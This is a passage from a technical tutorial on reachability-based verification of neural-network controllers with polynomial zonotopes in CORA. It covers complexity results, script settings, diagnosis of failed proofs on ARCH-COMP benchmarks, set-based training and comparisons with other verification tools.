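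The disadvantage of Bernstein polynomials is the number of coefficients. With $p$ factors that each have degree up to $m$, there are $(m+1)^p$ of them, or about 3.5 billion for 20 factors of degree 2. The interval bound needs only one pass through the generators.

Even exact support functions describe only the convex hull of a non-convex set, so for the arc $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ they cannot rule out the point $(0, 0.5)$. Splitting the arc into left and right halves rules it out. The zonotope enclosing the right half meets the vertical axis only at heights between -0.25 and 0, and the zonotope enclosing the left half is its mirror image, so neither contains the point.

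### Why the check is hard

The usual way to decide whether a polynomial zonotope touches an unsafe set combines enclosure and splitting:

1. Enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope. If this does not touch the unsafe set, the original doesn't either.
2. Otherwise, choose a point of the polynomial zonotope. If the point is in the unsafe set, the two sets intersect.
3. If neither test settles the matter, split a factor and repeat the procedure for both pieces.

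Huang and colleagues prove that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. It remains NP-hard even if the unsafe set is a half-space and every term is a product of two different factors.

Their proof starts from a known hard problem on graphs. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be divided into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. The problem is to find the smallest number of edges whose removal makes a given graph bipartite. Huang and colleagues give each vertex $i$ a factor $\alpha_i$ and form the one-dimensional set

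$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \tfrac12\,\alpha_i\alpha_j,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges. Each factor appears in a term only to the first power, so the minimum occurs where all factors are -1 or 1. These values divide the vertices into two groups. An edge within a group adds $\tfrac12$ and an edge between groups subtracts $\tfrac12$, so the minimum equals the smallest number of edges to remove minus half the number of all edges. An algorithm that quickly found the minimum would therefore also solve the graph problem.

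For example, removing one edge from a triangle makes it bipartite, so the minimum is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The interval bound treats each product as a separate factor, so for every graph it gives the value that would be correct if no edge had to be removed, which is $-1.5$ for the triangle.

The set in the proof has only one dimension, so the difficulty comes from the number of factors, not the number of state variables. This is a worst-case result, and many sets that arise in practice may be easy to check. Other operations, such as matrix products and quadratic maps, are fast partly because they build up a polynomial without finding its extremes.

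### Does splitting always converge?

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for doubt, one of which is that splitting can make the enclosure larger. For example, the interval bound for $\alpha^2$ is exactly $[0,1]$, but each half becomes $\tfrac14(1 + 2\alpha + \alpha^2)$, with the bound $[-0.25, 1]$. This particular loss is easy to avoid because the bound from before the split is still valid, so the software can keep it.

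The enclosing zonotope can also be arbitrarily larger than the set. For $\alpha \in [-1, 1]$, the Chebyshev polynomial $16\alpha^5 - 20\alpha^3 + 5\alpha$ stays between -1 and 1, but adding up the absolute values of its coefficients gives the interval $[-41, 41]$. The interval is even wider for Chebyshev polynomials of higher degree.

Despite this, Huang and colleagues prove that the enclosures converge to the true set if the algorithm splits all factors in turn. The error is never larger than the combined size of the dependent generators, and every full round of splits multiplies the bound on this size by at most

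$$\rho = \max_i \big(1 - 2^{-d_i}\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the exponents in term $i$ of the original set. Other orders also work, as long as the algorithm never ignores a factor forever.

The guarantee is very pessimistic. The highest total degree in the two-dimensional example is 4, so $\rho = 15/16$. Halving the bound would take eleven rounds that each split two factors, producing about four million pieces, although three pieces were enough to prove that $x_1 + x_2$ is positive.

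With many factors, however, splitting is difficult in practice. Huang and colleagues used CORA to plot a polynomial zonotope with about 50 dependent factors, from a system with uncertain, time-varying behaviour. After more than an hour, the plotted enclosure was still far from the true boundary. Splitting each of 50 factors once would produce about $10^{15}$ pieces. This is one example, and plotting is harder than checking because a plot must be accurate along the whole boundary, while a check needs accuracy only near the unsafe set.

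Even if the enclosures converge, the check may never end. When there is a gap between the set and the unsafe region, the enclosures eventually become tight enough to show that the two don't intersect. But if the two touch at only a single point, the algorithm may keep splitting without finding that point.

### Proving a violation

If the polynomial zonotope contains an unsafe point, that does not prove that the plant can reach it. For $a = b = 1$, the one-dimensional example set contains 0.25, but the real system never exceeds 0. If the limit were 0.2, this point would show only that splitting the factors further would not help.

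To prove a violation, CORA therefore finds a single run by simulation and then encloses it using reachability analysis. For a safety specification, this enclosure must lie entirely in the unsafe region at some time.

Proving a violation is usually much easier than verifying a safe controller, because the reachability analysis starts from a single point. The sets stay small, and few ReLU neurons have inputs that could be either positive or negative. Suppose the specification in the example requires a state of at most -0.05 after one cycle, and a simulation from $x = 0.5$ ends at 0. Setting $a = 0.5$ in the stored set gives $[-0.0625, 0.1875]$, which is too wide to prove a violation. A new reachability analysis from $x = 0.5$ gives exactly 0, which proves it.

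Tools differ in how they find and confirm runs that violate the specification. Sasaki and colleagues report that all three tools that attempted the double pendulum with the "more robust" controller found a violation. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, enclosed the run with sets and found a violation within eighteen control cycles. CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models with linear bounds for the network, simulated a run from the same starting point. CORA enclosed its violating run in a reachable set.

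Random simulation can easily miss a rare violation. If 1% of the initial states lead to one, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent random runs all miss it. Simulating from the corners of the initial set can also miss the worst case, which may lie elsewhere.

A violation also applies only to the loop that the tool analysed. For example, immrax found a run of the single pendulum that breaks the specification, while the other three tools verified the same benchmark. These verdicts are compatible because only immrax analysed the loop with continuous feedback.

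### What "unknown" means

The verdict "unknown" says nothing about how likely the controller is to be safe. There are three possible reasons for it:

- The computed set satisfies the specification, but the bound used to check it is too loose. Splitting factors or using a better bound can then complete the proof.
- The true reachable set satisfies the specification, but the computed set does not. The tool has to repeat the reachability analysis more accurately, for example with a divided initial set.
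- The controller violates the specification, but the simulations missed it.

If a point of the computed set lies in the unsafe region, the first reason is ruled out, but either of the other two is still possible. CORA returned "unknown" for the less robust double pendulum controller, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that it was safe after dividing the initial set into 225 and 72 boxes, respectively.

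A tool can sometimes give a partial result instead of "unknown". JuliaReach could not verify spacecraft docking for the full initial set, but it succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities, which leaves only the faster starts undecided.

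## Running a verification in CORA and diagnosing a failed one

A verification in CORA takes a short MATLAB script. The one below sets up the single pendulum, following the conventions that Althoff and colleagues describe for the 2026 version. Its settings are illustrative starting values. Sasaki and colleagues report that the CORA team tuned its settings for every benchmark and verified this one in 4.1 seconds.

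```matlab
% Plant: x(1) = angle, x(2) = angular velocity, u(1) = torque
f = @(x,u) [x(2); 2*sin(x(1)) + 8*u(1)];
plant = nonlinearSys(f);

% Controller and control cycle
nn = neuralNetwork.readONNXNetwork('controller.onnx');
sys = neurNetContrSys(plant, nn, 0.05);

% Initial set and time horizon
params.R0 = polyZonotope(interval([1.0; 0.0], [1.175; 0.2]));
params.tFinal = 1;

% Settings for the plant
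options.alg = 'poly';
options.tensorOrder = 3;
options.timeStep = 0.01;
options.taylorTerms = 4;
options.zonotopeOrder = 50;
options.intermediateOrder = 50;
options.errorOrder = 10;

% Settings for the network
options.nn.poly_method = 'regression';
options.nn.num_generators = 1000;

% Reachable set and specification
R = reach(sys, params, options);
safe = polytope([1 0; -1 0], [1; 0]);
spec = specification(safe, 'safeSet', interval(0.5, 1));
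res = check(spec, R);
```

If the network has $N$ outputs, CORA treats the first $N$ inputs of the plant as control inputs and the rest as uncertain inputs. A script that lists a disturbance before the torque would therefore run without an error but analyse the wrong system.

CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* lists ONNX, NNet, YML and Sherlock as supported file formats, and CORA can also convert networks from MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox. The network file may not contain the whole controller. In the competition, the ReLU controller for the cart benchmark TORA gives the right command only after the user subtracts 10 from its output, and the controller for the car benchmark only after the user subtracts 20. The user can build this subtraction into the network by adding a layer at the end, such as `nnLinearLayer(1,-10)` for TORA. Before a long run, it is worth calling `nn.evaluate`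 on a few states and comparing the commands with those of the real controller.

The last three lines define the specification, which covers fifty of the hundred time steps, and check it over those steps. If `res` is true, the specification holds; if it is false, the proof failed, but the specification may still hold.

For a reach specification, the user has to show that the computed reachable set lies inside the goal. CORA's `contains` function used to return false both when the set was not inside and when the function could not decide. Since the 2026 version, it also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases. A certified "false" applies only to the computed set, so the exact reachable set may still lie inside the goal.

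### The settings that matter

| Setting | What it controls | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| `options.alg` | How CORA simplifies the plant: `'lin'` or `'poly'` | `'poly'` is more accurate for strongly nonlinear plants but slower |
| `options.tensorOrder` | Order of the plant's Taylor expansion | 3 is more accurate than 2 but needs third derivatives |
| `options.timeStep` | Length of one plant step | Shorter steps have smaller errors, but there are more of them |
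| `options.zonotopeOrder` | Generators per dimension that the set may keep | A higher order keeps more dependencies but takes more time and memory |
| `options.errorOrder` | Generators per dimension when bounding the plant's approximation error | A lower order is faster but gives looser error bounds |
| `options.polyZono` | When to turn independent generators into dependent ones | Doing this more often keeps more relations but can enlarge the set |
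| `options.maxError` | Plant approximation error above which CORA splits the set | A lower limit gives tighter but more numerous sets |
| `options.nn.poly_method` | Neuron approximation: `'regression'`, `'singh'` or `'taylor'` | The best choice depends on the activation function |
| `options.nn.num_generators` | Total number of generators allowed inside the network | A higher limit keeps more dependencies but takes more time and memory |

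`tensorOrder` is one higher than the highest power CORA keeps. With a value of 2, CORA keeps the linear terms and bounds the quadratic ones as an error. The quadratic expansion of the pendulum therefore needs a value of 3.

`zonotopeOrder` limits the number of generators per dimension, while `num_generators` limits the total. With `num_generators` set to 1,000, a layer of 25 neurons can have an order of 40, but a layer of 256 neurons can only have an order of 3.9. A value that works well for the pendulum can therefore be far too low for a wider network.

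CORA can choose the degree of the neuron polynomials separately, using the automatic refinement described earlier. For the plant, the algorithms `'lin-adaptive'` and `'poly-adaptive'` automatically tune the time step, the expansion order and the zonotope order.

Splitting can happen in three places. The user can divide the initial set and run the analysis on each part. CORA can split a set during a plant step when the error exceeds `maxError`, but the default value of infinity turns this off. `nn.verify`, which checks a network without a plant, can also split, but its options, such as `num_splits` and `num_neuron_splits`, don't apply to the control loop.

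### Finding the cause of an "unknown"

CORA had difficulty with four controllers in the 2026 competition, each for a different reason. The table also includes two easier cases for comparison.

| Benchmark | Control cycles | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 20 | verified | 4.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | 95 s |
| CartPole | 500 | verified for a smaller initial set | 227 s |
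| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | unknown | 5.6 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | verified with recursive splitting | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | verified | 2.3 s |

Plotting the reachable set together with simulated runs is a good first step. If the runs come close to the limit, the specification leaves little margin, and even a tight enclosure may violate it. If the runs stay together while the set around them grows, the enclosure is probably too loose.

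To find the source of the excess, the user can change one setting at a time and compare the width of the set at a fixed time. If halving the time step makes the set much smaller, the excess comes from the plant step. If the set shrinks only with a higher generator limit, order reduction is removing too much. The user can also start a run from a very small initial set. If the computed set stays small, splitting the original initial set may work, but if it grows too, the approximations need to improve first.

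### Docking: the set explodes but the simulations look stable

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another. The plant is linear, so its dynamics do not curve the reachable set and its Taylor expansion is exact. The over-approximation must therefore come mainly from the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, and from order reduction.

A slightly loose enclosure can lead to an explosion because the approximation error of a tanh neuron grows faster than its input range. The linear approximation is off by up to 0.069 for inputs between -0.5 and 0.5, and by up to 0.342 for inputs between -1 and 1, so doubling the width makes the maximum error five times as large.

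Suppose a stable loop shrinks a set by a fifth in every cycle, and the approximation error of one such neuron is then added to its half-width $w$:

$$w_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,w + \big(\tanh w - w\,(1-\tanh^2 w)\big).$$

Below a half-width of about 0.64, the shrinking outweighs the error. With the same controller, a set that starts with a half-width of 0.6 eventually shrinks to a point, but one that starts at 0.7 grows to almost 5. The docking benchmark starts with a wide set, since each of the two position coordinates may vary by 36 metres and each velocity by 0.56 metres per second.

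The speed limit also leaves a margin of only 0.007 metres per second for some starting states. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so a thrust bound that is 0.09 newtons too loose for a single one-second cycle is enough to eliminate this margin.

Raising the generator limit can help, but it soon becomes impractical with quadratic approximations. An order of 50 in a layer of 256 neurons means 12,800 generators. If they were all dependent, a quadratic map would turn them into about 82 million before merging, and storing these for all 256 neurons in double precision would take 168 gigabytes. Linear approximations avoid this growth but have larger errors.

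Starting with smaller initial sets is probably better, because they reduce the error in every neuron. The first splits should test whether position or velocity contributes more to the growth. The user can also define the plant as a `linearSys` object instead of `nonlinearSys`, so that CORA uses its algorithms for linear systems. This simplifies the plant step but doesn't improve the network step.

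### CartPole: five hundred control cycles

In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole by moving back and forth. The network updates the command every 0.02 seconds, and the run lasts 10 seconds. From 8 seconds on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must stay between -0.001 and 0.001.

Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the enclosures looser. The reason is that every update brings a new approximation error. If a set shrinks by 2% per cycle and each cycle adds an error $e$, the errors build up to

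$$e + 0.98\,e + 0.98^2 e + \dots = 50\,e.$$

To stay within 0.001, the error in each cycle must be below 0.00002. If the controller updated only every 0.1 seconds and the set shrank at the same rate over time, the set would shrink by about 10% per cycle and the errors would add up to about $10\,e$. This assumes the error per cycle is the same in both cases.

The controller also receives the sine and cosine of the pole's angle instead of the angle itself, so in every cycle CORA must enclose two more nonlinear functions before the first layer of the network.

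The CORA team obtained a proof by reducing the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions. The proof covers only $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, of the original set's volume, so the verdict "verified" in the results table applies only to the reduced set.

Covering the full set with boxes of at most this size requires three boxes per dimension, or 81 in total. At 227 seconds each, verifying them one after another would take about five hours, but they could run in parallel. Some might fail, because the box that CORA verified is centred on the upright position, where the system is closest to its goal, and boxes near the corners start further away.

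### Double pendulum: unknown after six seconds

The double pendulum has two links, and all four state variables start between 1.0 and 1.3. The less robust controller must keep them between -1.7 and 2 for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after only 5.6 seconds. Since other tools verified this controller, CORA's enclosure must have been too loose.

The run has only 20 control cycles, as many as the single pendulum, so the number of updates does not explain the failure. The plant is a more likely cause. Its equations contain fractions with the denominator

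$$\tfrac12\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) - 1,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles of the two links. For real angles, this is never zero. For complex angles, it is zero when the difference is about $0.88\,i$, so a Taylor series around equal angles only converges for differences of less than 0.88. The difference is at most 0.3 at the start, but the specification allows it to reach 3.7. As the computed set becomes wider, a single Taylor expansion fits it less and less well.

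A first fix could be to use `'poly'` with a `tensorOrder` of 3 and a shorter time step. If the set still grows too much, the next step is to split the initial set, starting with the variables that contribute most to the width of the final set. The failed run was short enough that even 225 boxes, the number CROWN-Reach used, would take only about 21 minutes at the same time per box. CORA may need more or fewer boxes because its approximation errors are different.

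The names of the two controllers in this benchmark are misleading. CORA found a violation for the "more robust" one, but that controller has to meet a stricter specification, which limits all variables to between -1.5 and 1.5. So the two results do not show which controller is safer.

### Navigation: a network that is easier to verify

In the navigation benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle to a goal region. The competition provides a standard and a robust controller for this task. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer, and update every 0.2 seconds. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds. It took 412 seconds to verify the standard one and succeeded only with recursive splitting, which keeps dividing the parts whose proof fails.

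The difference lies in the training. The standard controller learned from individual states, whereas the robust one learned from sets of states.

#### Why the same function can be easy or hard to verify

Two networks can return exactly the same output for every input and still differ in how tightly a tool can enclose them. For example, both of these small networks compute $u = x$ for $x$ between -1 and 1:

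$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 1.$$

In the first network, each neuron's input can be positive or negative. With linear approximations, each neuron adds an error of up to 0.25 in either direction, and the computed output set is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. In the second network, the neuron's input is never negative, so no approximation is necessary and the output set is exactly $[-1,1]$.

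Both networks make the same errors on every training example, so training on individual points cannot favour the second. Set-based training can favour it because it also accounts for the size of the computed output set.

#### The training method

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the method for supervised learning, where the correct output for each training input is known. CORA surrounds the training input with a small zonotope and passes the whole zonotope through the network. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a combined loss:

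$$E_{\text{set}}(t,\mathcal{Y}) = (1-\tau)\,E_{\text{point}}(t,\mathcal{Y}) + \tau\,E_{\text{volume}}(\mathcal{Y}).$$

Here $t$ is the correct output and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the computed output set. The first term is an ordinary loss, such as the squared error, and the second measures the size of the set. CORA can measure this size by the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squared generator entries. In the example above, the F-radius is 1.06 for the first network and 1 for the second, so the loss favours the second.

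The parameter $\tau$ sets the weight of the output set's size in the loss. With $\tau = 0$, only the ordinary loss remains. With $\tau = 1$, a network that always returns the same command would minimize the loss, because its output set is a single point, but it would be useless as a controller.

Intermediate values of $\tau$ trade accuracy for a smaller output set. For example, a controller $u = vx$ with a single weight $v$ should return 1 for $x = 1$, and it is trained on the set of inputs within 0.1 of this value. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is $0.5\,(v-1)^2 + 0.05\,v$ for positive $v$. The minimum is at $v = 0.95$, where the output set is 5% narrower than at $v = 1$ and the command for $x = 1$ is off by 0.05.

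In CORA's training options, `method` selects set-based training, `noise` sets the radius of the input set, and `tau` sets the weight of the size term. The software computes many training sets at once on a graphics processor, using ordinary zonotopes rather than polynomial ones.

#### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Many controllers have no list of correct commands to learn from. The reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG instead trains two networks. The actor chooses commands, the critic estimates how much reward they will bring, and the actor learns to choose commands with high estimates. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the actor receives a set of states and returns a set of commands, and its training also depends on the size of these sets. CORA can use this set-based training for both networks or only the actor, and also offers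 it for TD3, a related algorithm.

Adversarial training is a more common way to make a controller robust. It searches for the most harmful disturbance of each training input and trains the network on it. In the experiments of *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adversarial training improved controllers only against the method used to find the disturbances, while set-based training made them formally verifiable for large disturbances. This is plausible because a search returns single points and may miss worse ones, but the developers of the set-based method ran the comparison themselves.

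The navigation result supports the claim for both CORA and CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach, which does not use zonotopes, needed 25 boxes for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. Still, the benchmark contains only one controller of each kind, and the two may take different routes around the obstacle. A route with more clearance is easier to verify regardless of how tight the sets are.

If the user can retrain the network, set-based training may save more time than any change to the verification settings. It doesn't help with a controller that is already in use and must stay as it is. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the method to networks that serve as barrier certificates, which are functions whose values prove that the system cannot get from its initial states to the unsafe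 ones.

### What a proof does not cover

A successful run proves a statement about the equations, the network and the time span in the script. For the pendulum, the proof covers the angle between 0.5 and 1 second. It does not cover later times, and applying it to a real pendulum requires several more assumptions.

#### Model error

The benchmark's pendulum has no friction, a massless rod and a mass of exactly 0.5 kilograms. If the real mass is up to 5% higher or lower, the factor 8 in front of the torque could lie between 7.6 and 8.4. CORA can include a constant but unknown parameter as an extra state variable with derivative zero. The network's output must not depend on this variable. A column of zeros in the first layer's weight matrix, for example, removes the dependence. Quantities that vary over time can enter the plant as uncertain inputs.

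A benchmark description can be ambiguous. For CartPole, the published formula for the pole's moment of inertia gives 0.0101, but the parameter list gives 0.0105, a difference of 4%, so a proof holds only for the value used in the script.

Measurements can show how much uncertainty a model needs. CORA's `conform` function helps establish reachset conformance, which means that the model's reachable sets contain all measurements from the real system. Conformance makes the model more credible, but the system may still behave differently in unrecorded situations.

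The network in the script also receives the exact state, whereas real sensors have errors. The proof does not cover these errors unless the user adds them to the model.

#### Timing

The `neurNetContrSys` object has one fixed sampling time. The pendulum proof therefore assumes that the torque changes exactly every 0.05 seconds and that the network takes no time to compute it. If the hardware takes 10 milliseconds, every command arrives 10 milliseconds late, and the proof no longer applies.

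Timing can determine the verification result. For example, immrax found a violation for the same pendulum controller under continuous feedback, where a run starting from the largest initial angle and velocity did not enter the safe range within 0.5 seconds.

#### Rounding

The formulas for sets assume exact arithmetic, but MATLAB normally uses double precision, which rounds each result by up to about one part in $10^{16}$. If the software does not always round bounds outwards, a computed set can be slightly too small. Such errors are tiny compared with a margin of 0.001, but they could matter if a set only just touches the limit.

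The real controller can also run the network at a different precision. Single-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of up to about 6 parts in $10^8$ per operation, so the deployed network may return slightly different commands from the verified one. If the user can bound this difference, they can account for it by adding a small uncertain input to the torque.

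## When polynomial zonotopes beat star sets and ordinary zonotopes

Other verification tools analyse the same control loops with different sets. None of them is best on every benchmark, and CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, is usually not the fastest. Its clearest success is on a quadrotor that may start from a wide range of states. Star sets can be tighter than polynomial zonotopes when the network has ReLU neurons and the plant is almost linear.

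### How the other tools run the loop

#### NNV: star sets

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. It passes star sets through the network and uses CORA for nonlinear plants.

Star sets can exactly represent the output of a ReLU network if the software splits the set at every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. In a control loop, every piece goes on to the next cycle, where it may split again. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early tools kept the number of sets down by merging them into convex hulls or intervals, which often caused large over-approximations.

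The triangle relaxation avoids splitting. For a neuron with input $x$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it encloses the output $y$ by three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

A star set can store this triangle by adding one coefficient for $y$ and the three inequalities. The triangle's area is $\tfrac12 |l|\,u$, half that of the parallelogram a zonotope uses. The table compares the triangle with the two quadratic approximations for polynomial zonotopes, including their error intervals.

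| Input interval | Triangle | Zonotope | Closed-form quadratic | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| $[-0.1, 1]$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| $[-1, 0.1]$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Regression gives the smallest area on the symmetric interval, but the triangle gives the smallest on the other two. On $[-1,1]$, the triangle is 0.5 high at $x=0$ and narrows to a point at both ends, while the closed-form quadratic enclosure is 0.25 high everywhere. The triangle is therefore tighter for inputs more than 0.5 from zero.

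The disadvantage of star sets is that finding the range of a neuron's input requires solving linear programs, whereas with a zonotope it only requires adding up absolute values.

#### JuliaReach: zonotopes and Taylor models

JuliaReach is a software suite written in Julia. In each control cycle, it encloses the current Taylor model in a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network, and then uses Taylor models again for the plant. For a ReLU neuron, the zonotope is the parallelogram from the table, so JuliaReach has the loosest of these enclosures when the input interval is symmetric.

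#### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds and Taylor models

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, bounds each network output from below and above by linear functions of the network's input and combines these bounds with a Taylor model of the plant. This preserves the linear part of the relation between state and command. If the result is too loose, the software splits the initial set and analyses the parts in parallel.

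The upper and lower bounds may have different slopes. For a ReLU neuron on $[-1,1]$, the upper bound is $(x+1)/2$, and any line $\lambda x$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The software can optimise $\lambda$, which can greatly affect the result.

#### One control cycle with each method

The earlier example with the controller $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the next state $x+u$ shows how these choices affect a control loop. The initial states lie between -1 and 1, so the true next states lie between -1 and 0.

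| Enclosure of the command | Next state |
|---|---|
| Box, unrelated to the state | $[-2, 1]$ |
| Linear bounds with $\lambda = 0$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| Zonotope | $[-1, 0.5]$ |
| Polynomial zonotope, closed form | $[-1, 0.25]$ |
| Linear bounds with $\lambda = 1$ | $[-1, 0]$ |
| Star set | $[-1, 0]$ |

The star set gives the exact range of the next state, $[-1,0]$, because $x-y$ equals -1, 0 and 0 at the triangle's corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A polynomial zonotope is looser here, even though it can represent curved sets, because a parabola cannot match the kink in the ReLU function.

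This advantage depends on preserving the relation between states and commands. A triangle is not a zonotope, so a plant algorithm that works with zonotopes would have to enclose it in one. Using the parallelogram would widen the result to $[-1,0.5]$, and using separate intervals for state and command would widen it to $[-2,1]$. The competition reports describe NNV as a combination of star sets, CORA and the model translator HyST. They do not explain how the plant analysis uses the star set, so it is unclear how much of the relation between state and command NNV keeps.

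Polynomial zonotopes give tighter bounds than star sets and ordinary zonotopes when the plant bends the reachable set. Suppose the states after one step are $(x, x^2)$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, and the next step subtracts the square of the first coordinate from the second. A polynomial zonotope represents these states as $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, so the subtraction gives $\alpha^2-\alpha^2=0$, which is exact. Star sets and ordinary zonotopes are convex, so any that contains these states also contains $(0,1)$, the midpoint between the states for $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The subtraction gives 1 at that point, so neither can give an upper bound below 1 without splitting.

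#### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes are a non-convex format that can represent ReLU networks exactly. They extend zonotopes with linear equations and with binary factors, which can only be -1 or 1. For example, the graph of a ReLU neuron on $[-1,1]$ consists of the points

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\xi_1 + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\xi_2, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_3 = b - 1, \quad \xi_1 - \xi_4 = b + 1,$$

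where $b$ is binary and each $\xi_i$ lies between -1 and 1. If $b=-1$, the first equation forces $\xi_2$ to be -1, so $y=0$ and $x$ runs from -1 to 0. If $b=1$, the second equation forces $\xi_1$ to be 1, so $x=y$ and both run from 0 to 1.

A hybrid zonotope needs one binary factor for each ReLU neuron whose input can change sign, so its description grows slowly even when the set has exponentially many pieces. Finding bounds is harder because it requires solving an optimisation problem over all the binary factors. A pendulum controller with 50 ReLU neurons could add up to 1,000 binary factors in twenty cycles. Sigmoid and tanh neurons and nonlinear plants still require approximations, because each piece of a hybrid zonotope is convex with flat sides.

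None of the four tools in the 2026 competition uses hybrid zonotopes, so its results cannot show how they compare in practice.

### The developers' original comparison

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their closed-loop method with six other tools when they introduced it. Besides JuliaReach, these were:

- Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to the whole network.
- ReachNN\*, which approximates the whole network with Bernstein polynomials.
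- Verisig, which rewrites the network as a dynamical system.
- Verisig 2.0, which uses Taylor models.
- POLAR, which combines Taylor models with Bernstein polynomials for single neurons.

The table shows some of the results. B1, B2 and B5 are plants with two or three state variables, and ACC is an adaptive cruise controller that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

| Benchmark | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
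|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | tanh | 8 s | POLAR, 25 s |
| B2 | sigmoid | 1 s | Verisig 2.0, 8 s |
| B2 | tanh | failed | POLAR, 3 s |
| B5 | sigmoid | 2 s | POLAR, 25 s |
| ACC | ReLU | 2 s | JuliaReach, 1 s |
| ACC | tanh | 2 s | POLAR, 312 s |
| TORA | ReLU | 13 s | Sherlock, 30 s |
| Unicycle | ReLU | 3 s | JuliaReach, 93 s |
| Single pendulum | ReLU | 1 s | JuliaReach and Sherlock, 1 s |

Polynomial zonotopes solved 17 of the 18 instances. Kochdumper and colleagues write that their method was significantly faster than all other tools on all but two benchmarks, but they don't name the two. In their table, JuliaReach was faster on ACC with ReLU neurons, and their method tied on the single pendulum and failed on B2 with tanh neurons.

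The failure on B2 is surprising because the benchmark has only two state variables and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Only POLAR solved it, even though Kochdumper and colleagues say that its remainder intervals grow rapidly. They do not explain why their own method failed.

The times are also difficult to compare. Kochdumper and colleagues ran their method on a 2.9 GHz quad-core computer and copied all other times from earlier papers because they wanted results for which each tool's developers had chosen the settings. However, the times for Sherlock came from a JuliaReach paper, and those for ReachNN\* from the Verisig 2.0 paper. A slower computer could explain some of the smaller differences, but hardly a factor of 30 on the unicycle or 150 on ACC with tanh neurons.

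NNV does not appear in this comparison. Kochdumper and colleagues did compare star sets with polynomial zonotopes, but only for a single pass through a network. They used random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and plotted the output sets for all inputs in $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$. For the ReLU network, the polynomial zonotope followed the non-convex shape of the true output set more closely than the star set or the zonotope did. Each plot uses the same network and inputs for every method, but there is only one plot per activation function and there are no measurements.

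### The competition from 2022 to 2026

The yearly competition gives a better comparison because the developers run their own tools. CORA first took part in 2022, alongside NNV, JuliaReach and POLAR. That year the developers timed their tools on their own machines, so the times also reflect differences in hardware (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*).

Since 2023, all tools have run on the same server. CROWN-Reach and GoTube joined in 2024, though GoTube gives only statistical guarantees, which hold up to a chosen confidence. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reports speed-ups on TORA of up to a factor of ten over the previous year, for JuliaReach with the ReLU controller and for NNV with the other two controllers. NNV took part again in 2025 but not in 2026.

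The next table gives the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report for three of the tools. It covers the eleven instances that at least one of these tools verified for the full initial set, excluding the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS. That benchmark runs in discrete time and switches between several networks, so CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms for it. Numbers in brackets show how many parts the initial set was divided into.

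| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.12 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s (12) |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
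| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 412 s (recursive) | 135 s (640) | not verified |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |

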